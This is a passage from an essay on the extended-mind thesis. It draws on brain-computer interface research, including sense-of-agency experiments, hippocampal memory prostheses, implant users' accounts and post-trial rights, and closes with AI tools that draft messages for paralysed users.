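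It is also unclear whether better players do more of this. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, followed two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. One of them made unnecessary turns with 4% of pieces as a beginner and 7% as an expert, even though he was getting faster. The extra turns do not seem to have been slips of the finger, which should affect all shapes equally, because they were concentrated in a few shapes and came before he would normally have settled on an orientation. However, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, reached the opposite conclusion. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, questions the distinction between actions that gather information and actions that advance a goal, because the two overlap so much and a single turn can do both.

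The early turns are evidence against the simplest tool view, in which the player thinks first and then presses the button to carry out the decision. They aren't evidence for extended over embedded cognition, because defenders of either view would expect the same keystrokes.

### "Was it you who generated the movement?"

Most people feel in control of their movements nearly all the time, which makes the sense of agency hard to study. With an implant, experimenters can separate what a person tries to do from what happens next. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues did this in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022) with a man who had a spinal cord injury and two years' experience with a BCI. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When the decoder recognised an attempted movement, a device on his forearm stimulated the muscles to move his own hand.

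In each trial he tried to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. A screen hid his real hand from view and showed a life-size virtual one instead. The feedback matched the movement he had been asked to make in half the trials and was the opposite in the rest. He then said whether he had been in control and rated his confidence from 0 to 100.

When only the virtual hand gave useful feedback, he claimed control in 93.8% of matching trials and 5.2% of mismatched ones. The figures were similar, 97.5% and 8.8%, when he had to rely on what he could feel of his own hand. In a third experiment the two could disagree:

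| Virtual hand | His own hand | He felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| Intended movement | Intended movement | 100% |
| Opposite movement | Intended movement | 68.9% |
| Intended movement | Opposite movement | 52.2% |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 7.6% |

What he felt therefore mattered somewhat more than what he saw, which is surprising because he could not sense the position of his fingers. Serino and colleagues suggest that he may have learned which skin sensations accompanied each movement, since he could identify the stimulated movements without looking.

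The mismatched trials imitate a decoder that gets an action wrong, and the participant nearly always disowned the action when both kinds of feedback were wrong. Before his hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Once it was moving, the activity looked more like the movement the hand was making. If the muscles had closed the hand when he meant to open it, the activity now gave the decoder less evidence for opening and more for closing. A mistake could therefore make the decoder's next reading worse, while a correct movement made it better. Merely seeing the wrong movement on the screen had no such effect.

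People don't always notice when a system has changed what they did. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that mismatched feedback usually weakened the sense of agency, but not when it corrected a poorly controlled action. If this holds for everyday devices, users could feel responsible for all their movements, including those a decoder improved without their noticing.

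### Measuring agency with a clock

When asked whether they were in control, people may work out the answer from what they see instead of reporting a feeling. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure based on how people perceive time. When people press a button that causes a tone, the press and the tone seem closer together than they were. This happens much less when someone else moves their finger.

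In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) extended the method to intention. The same implanted man watched a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds while he closed his hand on a ball, which set off a tone 0.3 seconds later. He then reported where the dot had been when he intended to move, when his hand moved, or when he heard the tone. In some sessions the researchers left out one part of the sequence, either closing his hand when he had not intended to move or detecting his intention and leaving the hand still.

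He judged all these events to have happened earlier than they did, so only the differences between his estimates matter. He placed an intended movement 526 milliseconds before its true time but an unintended one only 355 milliseconds before it. Intending the movement therefore seemed to shift its perceived time about 170 milliseconds earlier, towards the intention. When his hand stayed still, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when it moved. The average activity of the recorded neurons began to rise 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention to move, although the researchers put the uncertainty at about 120 milliseconds either way.

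This is better evidence of a genuine feeling than a yes-or-no answer, but the feeling also depends on things unrelated to who caused the movement. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) returned to the trials in which the man saw one movement and felt another. His motor cortex had a rhythm of about eight cycles a second, and the point it had reached in its cycle a quarter of a second before his hand moved helped to predict whether he would later claim the movement as his own.

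Bertoni and colleagues then asked 30 healthy people wearing electrode caps to close a virtual hand by imagining the movement, and to rate their control from 1 to 9. In the trials the researchers analysed, participants believed their brain activity controlled the hand, but it did not. A similar rhythm in their brain activity before the hand moved still predicted how much control they felt over these movements they had not caused. The rhythm might well help the brain compare intentions with results, as the researchers propose.

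All three studies of the implant rely on one highly practised man, so nobody knows how typical he is. Serino and colleagues acknowledge that his training or his injury may have changed his brain in ways that affected the results.

### An extra hand that nobody controlled

Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, extended the idea of false control. They seated 36 people at a table with both hands in view and projected a virtual left hand between the two. The participants wore caps and believed that a computer would recognise when they imagined the extra hand closing, but the caps were not connected, and the hand closed at random in 80% of the trials.

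The participants reported strong feelings of owning and controlling the virtual hand, without feeling that they had lost either of their own. At certain points the virtual fingers suddenly appeared to break with a cracking sound, while sensors measured how much people's hands sweated. The sweating response was much stronger while they believed they were in control than at the start and end of the session, when they knew they were not. It also grew as the session went on. The comparison with a separate baseline session is less reliable, because only eight of the 36 participants returned for it.

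Conversely, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give a computer, even though they plainly helped cause those results. The study distinguishes this feeling from the judgement a person makes afterwards, so someone could lack the feeling and still accept responsibility.

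Users of real BCIs can also be unsure whether they caused an action. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven people who tried to operate a computer with a consumer headset reported only partial or low control. One said, "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it." Such headsets can be unreliable, so the computer may sometimes have responded when the user didn't intend it to.

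Making users feel more in control of a BCI than they are can affect how well they do. *Mine Works Better* reports that, in earlier studies, falsely positive feedback helped people who were bad at activating a BCI but made those who had been good at it worse.

Even an accurate feeling of owning a virtual hand would be evidence about the body more than about the mind, since the person would at most have gained a hand. *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* (Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro, 2016) describes people who felt they owned a humanlike robot's body even though it responded with a noticeable delay. Their feeling of ownership is not evidence that the robot helped them decide what to do.

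### Brains and decoders that adapt to each other

Adaptation in the brain does not depend on what users believe about a device, so it might seem to be better evidence. BCIs are unusually good for studying this adaptation. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, and that the decoder completely determines how their activity moves the cursor. With a natural arm, thousands of unrecorded neurons also contribute to the movement.

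In 2009 Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena kept the decoder and the set of recorded neurons fixed while monkeys practised moving a cursor over many days. The monkeys improved, and their neurons settled into a stable pattern of activity that the monkeys could recall in later sessions. Since the decoder had not changed, the improvement must have come from the monkeys learning a skill, much as they might have learned to use a joystick.

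Some decoders are much harder to learn than others. The neurons in a brain area don't vary independently, and most of their joint activity stays within a limited set of patterns, which researchers call a neural manifold. Suppose that two neurons always speed up and slow down together. Let u₁ and u₂ be how far each is above or below its usual firing rate, and suppose the decoder sets the cursor's speed to the right, v, by adding them:

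v = u₁ + u₂

If an experimenter reverses the rule, so that v = −(u₁ + u₂), the monkey has to slow both neurons to move the cursor right. This is confusing at first, but the monkey can already produce the pattern it needs. Now suppose the rule becomes

v = u₁ − u₂

As long as the two neurons change by the same amount, v is zero and the cursor doesn't move. To move it, the monkey has to learn to separate the activity of two neurons that normally work together.

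In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues compared changes of these two kinds, using many more neurons. Monkeys generally adapted within hours to a new decoder that used their existing patterns of activity, but had great difficulty with one that required patterns outside the usual set. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* uses simulated networks to investigate why the two differ so much. In a 2026 simulation, *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, the harder kind of change also produced larger errors. Simulations can suggest an explanation but don't show that monkeys' brains work the same way. The limit applies only to quick learning, and monkeys might manage the harder decoders with longer practice.

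Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by adapting the decoder to the user. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, describe a shift from fixed decoders to ones that adjust as the brain signals change. Harrell's speech decoder, for example, learned from the sentences he marked as correct. Such decoders are more convenient, but if performance improves while the brain and the decoder are both changing, it is hard to tell which one caused the improvement. Because the brain has less adapting to do when the decoder adapts more, a user whose brain has hardly changed might have the better-fitted device.

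Palermos's test requires a person and a device to keep affecting each other while the thinking goes on. Retraining the decoder is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A monkey using a fixed decoder sees the cursor drift and changes its brain activity, which moves the cursor again, so the monkey and the device affect each other from moment to moment even though the decoder's settings never change. A decoder that retrains overnight on the previous day's recordings adapts to its user, but while the user is speaking, the user might still affect the decoder without being affected by it.

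### Implants that help people form memories

Devices that stimulate the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories, are more directly involved in cognition than a cursor is. Researchers have concentrated on two neighbouring regions, CA3 and CA1. CA3 sends signals to CA1, which passes them on to other parts of the brain. A mathematical model learns what CA1 normally does in response to CA3:

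probability that a CA1 cell fires = F(recent CA3 activity, the cell's own recent activity)

The implant can then stimulate CA1 with the pattern that the model predicts. In principle, this would carry the signal past a damaged connection. *Memory Prosthesis* describes an early test in which researchers used chemicals to damage the connection between the two regions in rats. When the rats had to remember something over a delay, they succeeded more than 90% of the time with the device and less than 50% without it.

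In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a version of this in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The patients saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on each patient's own brain activity improved their performance by 37% over baseline, and a later recognition test showed a gain of 35%. These are relative improvements, so they don't mean patients remembered 37 more images out of every hundred.

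A successor published in 2024, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, used fixed stimulation patterns meant for particular kinds of content. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in about 15% and worsening in roughly 7 or 8%. A device that sometimes makes memory worse is far less dependable than Otto's notebook.

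According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, electrical stimulation patterns taken from a patient's own successful attempts work significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency. The benefit therefore depends at least partly on the pattern, not just on making the hippocampus more active. This makes it more plausible that the device does some of the work of the hippocampus, although it could also be prompting the patient's own cells to do that work better.

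None of these devices stores memories the way Otto's notebook stores addresses. The model contains numbers describing how activity in one region usually leads to activity in another. The 2024 version also keeps stimulation patterns for kinds of content, but a pattern is useful only when the device delivers it to the hippocampus. Patients received the stimulation while looking at an image and had to recognise it later. If stimulation helped them remember the image, the lasting record was presumably in the brain.

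In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded activity patterns from trained rats and used them to stimulate others that had not practised the task with longer delays. The recipients did better. The researchers conclude that the stimulation triggered the kind of encoding the task required, which is different from giving a rat the memory of something another rat had seen. The experiment also shows that a useful pattern can come from another animal.

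These devices come closer than any cursor implant to Clark's example of Diva, whose silicon circuit did part of the work when she divided numbers. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of damaged memory regions, because stimulating a network can stop working once the network has deteriorated too far. The device in the rats with damaged connections seems to have replaced that output. If it turned CA3 signals into the output that CA1 would normally have produced, it performed a step in forming a memory. The human results are less clear because the patients' own hippocampus was still contributing. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another 2026 review, calls present memory implants largely exploratory.

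Even a complete success would not show that notebooks can hold beliefs, because these implants, like Diva's circuit, bypass perception and action.

### Tools that feel like part of the body

A BCI could feel as much like part of its user as a bow can to a practised violinist, and change the user's brain as much, without doing any of the user's thinking. Years of playing have changed the violinist's brain to suit the bow, and she hardly notices it in her hand. She may feel that it is part of her and be miserable with a borrowed one, but it is still a tool for making the sounds she wants.

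The Tetris and memory experiments examine more closely what the external aid contributes, but defenders of embedded cognition can accept those results too. They can say that rotating a piece gives the player's brain better information, and that stimulation helps a patient's hippocampus do its own work. The rats with damaged connections are the hardest case for them, because the device may have replaced a step that the brain could no longer perform.

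## What implant users report, and what removal shows

Participants in laboratory experiments answer narrow questions, such as whether they caused a hand to move. People who have used a device for months or years can also describe how it fits into their lives and whether it has changed them. According to *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a 2019 review of research on users' views, most studies instead dealt with how usable and practical the technology was.

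### From "part of me" to a tool

For *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020), Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine people aged 24 to 77 who had tried BCIs in medical research. They asked how it felt to operate one, how other people reacted, and whether it gave users more power over their lives or made them more dependent. Only two of the nine, whom the researchers call Neil and Nicole, had implants. Both had electrodes in the motor cortex and moved a robotic arm. Six of the others used electrode caps, and the ninth tried a system based on infrared light that did not work for him.

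Everyone who got a BCI to work felt that they were the one acting. One man said the system carried out his command about 95% of the time, and that even when it did something else, "it was me who was active". Users were less sure what to blame for mistakes. Some thought they hadn't concentrated hard enough, while one user, Nicole, said the fault was usually in the training, hardware or software. Users also tended to say "I did" about a success and "there was a wrong command" about a failure.

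They disagreed much more about what the device was to them. Neil said it usually felt like "using a tool". A 77-year-old woman with ALS, who painted with a BCI at home, called it a friendly helper and said it had enriched her life without changing who she was. Nicole felt that the robotic arm had become part of her by about the second day of training, and began to say "I moved my arm". She accepted a machine as part of her body more readily than any other user, but her idea of her mind was quite traditional. She came to think of her brain as the most important part of her, because it still worked when her body didn't. None of the nine described themselves as a cyborg.

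In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the fifteen people in Australia who had received an implant that warned them of epileptic seizures. They interviewed five in person, for about an hour each, and one by email. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a unit below the collarbone passed on the data. Software fitted to each person's recordings looked for patterns that seemed to precede a seizure. A hand-held device then gave a visual or audible warning so the user could take medication or get somewhere safe.

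Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. Patient 1 said this had not changed him as a person. Patient 4 mostly ignored the warnings and didn't consider the technology an integral part of themselves. Patient 6 had found the device "like an alien" at first, but said that eventually "it was me, it became me". Patient 3, however, became depressed. She had coped with her epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, but the device seemed to be always beeping and always red, which kept reminding her of it. She felt she had no control over what she was going to do.

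### What users can and cannot tell us

These answers do not directly establish where a mind ends. Neil and Nicole used similar implants for similar tasks, but he felt he was using a tool and she felt she had gained an arm. If their feelings settled the matter, the same technology would be part of Nicole but not of Neil, which is possible but would need an argument. People also use the phrase "part of me" very broadly. Three of the six people with the seizure implant used it, or nearly the same words, about their epilepsy, and nobody would conclude that epilepsy does some of their thinking.

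Feeling that something is alien doesn't show that it lies outside the mind, either. People's hated memories and unwanted thoughts are still their own. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that first-person accounts don't provide enough context to judge their accuracy, and suspect that Patient 6, who felt that nothing could stop her, had a distorted view of her own abilities. In the laboratory, people have felt that they owned and controlled a virtual hand that was moving at random.

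Users are much better witnesses to how they rely on a device. Patient 4, who ignored the warnings, clearly didn't depend on them as Otto depends on his notebook. Patient 6 seems to have come much closer to that kind of dependence, since she relied on the device to decide when she could safely bake or take a shower. Interviews can therefore supply some of the facts needed to apply tests for extended minds, even though users have no special authority on whether the tests are right.

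Both studies are small. Kögel and colleagues recruited most of their participants through research teams or other users, and Gilbert and colleagues don't think their results generalise to other patients. The results do show that the same device can affect people in opposite ways, which is a good reason to prepare patients for either.

### Patient R

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman whom ethicists often call Patient R, took part in the same seizure trial. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* quotes her as saying of the device, "We became one." It warned her of seizures, so she could plan her days and live an almost normal life. Then the manufacturer went bankrupt, and in 2013 she had to have the implant removed, although she wanted to keep it.

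Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) explain in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs* why she had so little choice. An implant needs new batteries, recalibration and software updates, but those who run or pay for a trial are not legally required to provide them afterwards unless the trial agreement says so. Keeping an unsupported implant would have exposed her to harm. She described the removal as traumatic and said she felt she had lost a part of herself that could never be replaced.

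Her account resembles Patient 6's, and the trial had only fifteen participants, so they may be the same woman. If so, the most striking reports of becoming one with this device come from a single person.

There is a reasonable case that Leggett's mind had extended into the device. She had the forecasts with her all the time, trusted them and used them in most of her decisions. The software had been fitted to her brain, and taking medication after a warning could change the brain activity used for the next forecast. When she lost the device, she lost abilities she had come to think of as her own.

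An embedded theorist would say that she did the planning herself, using the forecasts as information. A sailor without weather reports also plans worse. The implant read directly from her brain, but its warnings reached her through her eyes and ears, so in that respect it was more like Otto's notebook than Diva's silicon circuit.

A sense organ may be a better comparison than a notebook or a weather report. The implant let Leggett detect something about her body that she could not otherwise perceive. Someone who goes blind loses much of the information they used to plan with, and may feel like a different person, but few people would call eyes part of the mind. Leggett could likewise have lost part of herself, but not part of her mind, when the implant was removed.

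Her grief is also hard to attribute to the missing device alone. Her seizures came without warning again, and a company's finances had determined what happened inside her body. Trials can give participants companionship and a purpose too. When Nicole's study ended, she missed having a job and colleagues even more than she missed the robotic arm.

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, sorts Leggett's losses by kind. Her seizures returned, she suffered distress, and she could no longer see herself as someone able to plan and decide. She also lost the abilities that, on the extended view, had been partly located in the device. Only this last description assumes that her mind extended into the device, and an embedded theorist could describe the same loss as the removal of a support for abilities located in her brain. Both sides would expect her to be devastated, so her case can't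 decide between the two views.

### Could damaging a device be an assault?

If a device is part of someone's mind, then breaking it may be worse than damaging their property. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos recalls an argument he made with the philosopher Adam Carter in 2016. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some devices become parts of their users' minds, because the two keep interacting as the user carries out a mental task.
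2. Whatever is part of a person's mind is part of the person.
3. Deliberately damaging part of a person can be an assault.
4. So deliberately damaging one of these devices can be an assault.

Critics of extended minds reject premise 1 for ordinary devices such as laptops. But someone who accepts it can still reject premise 2, since Otto's notebook might hold some of his beliefs without being part of him. Palermos admits that such a change in the law would be highly contentious and that deciding which devices count is hard. Under his interaction test, it is also unclear whether a vandal who smashes a woman's laptop overnight has assaulted her. She interacts with it continuously while writing an essay, but she isn't using it when the vandal smashes it.

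Palermos also concludes that if minds extend, some of the information in a phone is mental data and should have as much protection as the contents of a brain. He considers whether this protection should be absolute, so that no court could order access, or whether companies should make the data impossible for anyone else to read. He recognises that this might make terrorist attacks harder to prevent.

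Carter (2020) applies similar reasoning to freedom of thought, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights guarantees. In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, Otto has an implant that sends his appointments straight to online storage when he thinks a command. If someone secretly deletes an appointment, Otto loses a belief without reconsidering it, which on Carter's account violates his freedom of thought. So does planting a belief that bypasses his judgement and that he can't easily give up. Critics such as Rupert could accept much of this for an implant, which would be like Diva's circuit, but not for a phone.

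Other philosophers start from a right to mental integrity. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity", though courts have not clearly defined the mental part. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) ask how the extended mind thesis would affect this right, without defending the thesis. If the thesis is true, the right might protect a brain implant from interference, but it would also cover far more than brains and implants. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, altering an entry interferes with his mind, so devices that act on the brain would no longer be a uniquely serious threat to it.

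In *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) argues that extending the mind may not make people much more vulnerable. He says mental integrity mainly concerns conscious processes, while the processes that can extend, on the best-known version of the thesis, are unconscious ones such as stored beliefs. The distinction is sound, but interference with stored beliefs can soon affect conscious decisions. If someone changes "53rd Street" to "51st Street" in Otto's notebook, his conscious experience stays the same for the moment, but the change determines where he will decide to walk.

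Patient 3's case makes it harder to justify protecting every device that extends a mind. Cassinadri observes that her implant met the same general conditions as Leggett's. It was physically close to her brain, interacted with it continuously and played a large part in her mental life. But it made that life worse. He therefore proposes a right with two layers. The more important layer protects the living person from harmful influences that bypass their reasoning, including those from their own device. The other protects the device from tampering, but only if it has become part of the person's self. He thinks this requires the person to experience the device as part of themselves and to be able to judge whether it serves their aims.

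This explains why Patient 3 had no interest in preserving her implant, but it has an awkward consequence for people like Neil. Someone who regards an implant as a tool may need it as much as someone who regards it as part of themselves, and should not have to describe it differently to get the same protection.

### Protection based on dependence and harm

Strong protection for implant users doesn't depend on settling where minds end. Cassinadri and Ienca conclude that Leggett's treatment violated her rights whether or not the implant was part of her mind. Even if it wasn't, she lost something crucial to her ability to manage her life, against her will and with severe distress. They think the extended view strengthens the case by revealing a kind of harm that others may overlook.

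A court could ask how much someone depends on a device, whether anything could replace it, and what its loss would do to them. Expert witnesses can help answer these difficult but ordinary questions, whereas nobody could give a court comparable help with the boundary of a mind, because philosophers disagree about it. This approach also covers devices that do none of the user's thinking. Harrell's speech implant, for example, mostly replaces nerves and muscles, and taking it away would be a terrible thing to do to him. Medical researchers already have reason to think this way, since Tu lists the loss of functions that participants may depend on as a safety problem of implanted BCIs.

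The extended view could still affect how serious a wrong is, because removing part of a person is usually worse than ceasing to supply an aid. But even if Leggett's implant was only an aid, a team that operates on a person's brain and invites her to rely on the result has stronger obligations than a shop that stops selling batteries. Goering, Brown and Klein (2024), in *Brain Pioneers and Moral Entanglement*, argue that the relationship between researchers and participants creates responsibilities after a trial. Their argument doesn't require any claim about extended minds.

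Neither approach determines who should pay when a company has no money. The United States has no uniform requirement to provide any services after a neural implant study, according to *What happens after a neural implant study*. Some participants have their implants removed, and others live with a deactivated one. According to *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, continued use takes specialist care, technical expertise and a lot of money, and may be impossible if a device turns out to be unsafe or has no commercial future. A court could declare an implant part of someone's mind and punish anyone who deliberately damaged it, but the user would still need engineers to maintain it.

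### What implant users ask for

On 10 November 2026 the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of trial participants, published its own recommendations, *OUR BCI* (2026). Members worked them out over a year of online discussions, and two Canadian academics organised the process and helped with the drafting. The Coalition's founder, Ian Burkhart, was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident in 2010 and had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex for seven and a half years. He went to the laboratory two or three days a week for four hours at a time, which he compares to a part-time job, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

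The recommendations cover 13 areas, beginning with how people find out about trials. The Coalition wants candidates to be able to talk to people who have already taken part, and to get help judging a trial's surgical support, finances, data practices and plans for after it ends. It also objects to doctors who don't mention trials because they fear that doing so would amount to recommending them.

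The Coalition takes a more modest position on brain data than Palermos does. It describes the data as the participant's personal information, whereas he would give some data the same standing as thoughts. Palermos worries mostly about other people gaining access, but the participants also want access themselves. Newsroom America reports that they ask to see their own brain data whenever they want, and to be free to show it to their own doctors despite embargoes or non-disclosure agreements.

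They also want researchers to commit to maintaining devices for a reasonable period after a trial. Devices can need repeated work from engineers, as Harrell's system did, so maintaining one means more than leaving the electrodes in place. The length of a reasonable period presumably depends on the device and on how much its user has come to rely on it.

The Coalition doesn't speak for every implant user, and someone like Patient 3, who wasn't glad of her device or its warnings, may be less likely to join such a group. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the Coalition hopes they will lead to a code of practice that ethics boards, funders and regulators can enforce. In the meantime, it asks research teams to turn them into written plans with clear responsibilities, deadlines and funding.

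## AI assistants that draft a person's words and ideas

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. In 2025 he used it to move a cursor and answer questions on the social network X. For some of the answers, he had Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turn a piece of text into full replies. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review, according to Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

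The language models in Harrell's speech implant help to work out which words he has tried to say, whereas Grok wrote sentences that Smith had not tried to say. On another occasion, AI software supplied the idea as well. A friend wanted suggestions for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith picked an option recommending a bouquet of carrots, which he called a creative and funny idea. Smith gave the advice and would have had to apologise if it had been badly received, but he hadn't thought of the carrots himself, just as Hawking hadn't thought of the jokes his assistants made for him.

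Musk controls Neuralink, xAI and X, so his companies made the implant, drafted the replies and published them. Tangermann gives no evidence that Musk influenced what Smith posted, but readers of the posts would find it hard to tell whether he had.

Mark, who has ALS and a Synchron implant, tried a similar feature in 2024. That July, Synchron announced that it was using OpenAI's models to suggest text replies based on the context and the user's emotion. Mark told CNBC that one or two clicks now gave him most of a sentence. The suggestions often matched what he would normally say, including the occasional swear word. He could still speak, so he had other ways to say what he wanted and was probably a good judge of the match. But he had used the feature only occasionally for about two months, and he used the implant mainly in practice sessions with the company.

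### Choosing a draft and correcting a word

When Harrell corrects a decoded sentence, he compares it with the one he tried to say. Smith may have had no sentence in mind before Grok drafted a reply, so he could only judge whether the draft was acceptable.

When someone clicks a suggested reply, the click doesn't show how closely the reply matches what they had in mind. Suppose a friend asks a paralysed man whether he is coming on Saturday, and the software offers "Yes, looking forward to it", "Sorry, I can't" and "What time?" If he has already decided to go, choosing the first reply is much like correcting a word. If he wants to say that he'll come as long as his sister can drive him, he must either spell that out slowly or choose a less accurate reply. If he hasn't thought about Saturday at all, the list may determine which options he considers.

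The click also carries little information, since choosing one of four equally likely drafts takes only log₂ 4 = 2 bits. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 15-word reply might contain 75 bits, nearly all of them from the model and the conversation so far. But the number of bits a person supplies doesn't measure authorship. Someone who says "yes" to a marriage proposal conveys one bit, and the decision is entirely their own. Supplying so few bits matters more when the reply is supposed to show how a person thinks or what they are like.

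*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) distinguishes control over releasing a message from control over how it is expressed. Smith decided what to post, so he kept the first kind of control, but he gave up some of the second. Synchron's chief executive, Thomas Oxley, told CNBC that the most important function of Mark's BCI was to preserve his ability to make choices. A list of drafts preserves that ability only if the user can still say something that isn't on the list reasonably easily.

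A review of speech implants, *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), recommends using the term "co-expression" for systems that paraphrase or predict what comes next, and letting users switch these functions off. The term is a sensible label for Smith's replies. But disclosing AI help may harm disabled people more than others. According to *I, Robot?* (2025), earlier research found that people who use communication aids worry about seeming lazy or inauthentic when they rely on AI-generated responses. Healthy executives, by comparison, are rarely asked who wrote their posts. *I, Robot?* examines a model trained on one user's past messages. Drafts from such a model would probably sound more like the user, which would also make it harder to notice when the idea in a message came from the model.

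### Clark on generative AI

Clark sees such arrangements as continuing a very old practice. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), he argues that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which readily take in resources from outside the body. He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. If people have always thought with the help of pens, diagrams and one another, thinking without aids is a poor standard for judging what AI does to them. A better question is which aids to build into one's thinking, and on what terms. An embedded theorist could agree, because a long history of relying on tools does not show that the tools were ever parts of anyone's mind.

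Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, think the danger lies in unstructured delegation, where people let a system judge and evaluate for them without forming new habits that keep their own judgement in use. They suggest requiring AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. People could follow this advice whether or not AI is part of the self.

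In *AI Extenders* (2019), José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold placed AI tools on a scale. It runs from systems that work largely apart from their users to processes that users have internalized so completely that they no longer need the tool, with AI extenders in between. The scale is useful because two people can use the same chatbot in opposite ways. One student asks it for a finished essay, while another argues with it about each paragraph and eventually writes well without it.

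### A word on the tip of the tongue

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that generative AI needs a new category. In their example, a speaker is describing the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing as too difficult but can't find the right word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully finishes the sentence with it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine software supplying the word instead. They call the result "midtended" because it falls between intended creation, which comes from within the person, and extended processes, which bring in outside materials.

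They argue that the usual examples of extended minds involve passive aids. Otto's notebook does not add entries itself, so when he uses it smoothly, it is reasonable to think he is in control. Smooth use no longer supports that conclusion when the aid also generates something. They describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's strokes. The player may feel completely at one with the racket while it changes what she does too quickly for her to notice. The experiment in which people kept their sense of agency when a system corrected a poorly controlled action suggests that this could happen.

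Midtended cognition also depends on how small the contributions are as the person and the software alternate. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place it between conversation, where people exchange complete utterances, and the processes inside a brain. Software that completes a phrase as someone writes is therefore a better example than Grok writing a whole reply, which is closer to conversation.

"Abstruse" is a persuasive example because the speaker already held the opinion, recognised the word as the one he wanted, and could have rejected "obscene". The carrot example is different because Smith had no half-formed thought about carrots to complete. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo treat the AI's interventions as part of the person's own creative process, which seems more plausible when the AI supplies a missing word than when it supplies the idea.

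It is still unclear why the software's suggestion should be part of the speaker's thinking if the colleague's was not. One possible reason is that the colleague, like Hawking's students, has a mind of her own, so the thought that produced the word was already hers. If a chatbot has no mind, its suggestions don't already belong to someone else. But this doesn't show that the work behind a suggestion belongs to the user, who may have no idea how the system arrived at it.

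### A chatbot and Otto's notebook

Two of the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set in 1998 fit a chatbot quite well. Anyone with a phone can have it constantly at hand, and it answers within seconds. It is less dependable as a store of information, because the same question can produce different answers on different days.

Automatic trust is more of a problem. Many people accept what a chatbot tells them without checking, so they often meet this condition, but it is unwise to do so. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes a New York attorney who used ChatGPT for legal research and ended up with a brief containing invented quotations and citations. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he wrote the entries himself. Checking everything an assistant produces makes it safer to use but less like a memory.

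The condition that a person must have endorsed the information in the past excludes most of what a chatbot produces, because nobody can have already endorsed a newly generated sentence. An assistant that stores a person's notes and repeats them accurately could meet the condition, and the notes would then be ordinary candidates for extended belief. An assistant that summarises the notes might add something the person never accepted.

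These conditions concern stored beliefs, however, and drafting is a process. A defender of extended cognition can return to the parity principle. Ideas often occur to people, who then keep or reject them without knowing where they came from. If an idea that occurs to someone in the bath is part of their thinking, a chatbot's suggestion can't be ruled out just because it is new and the person hasn't endorsed it. This is a better argument for including AI than any comparison with Otto. Its weakness is that an idea in the bath comes from the person's own memories and concerns, while most chatbots draw mainly on what other people have written.

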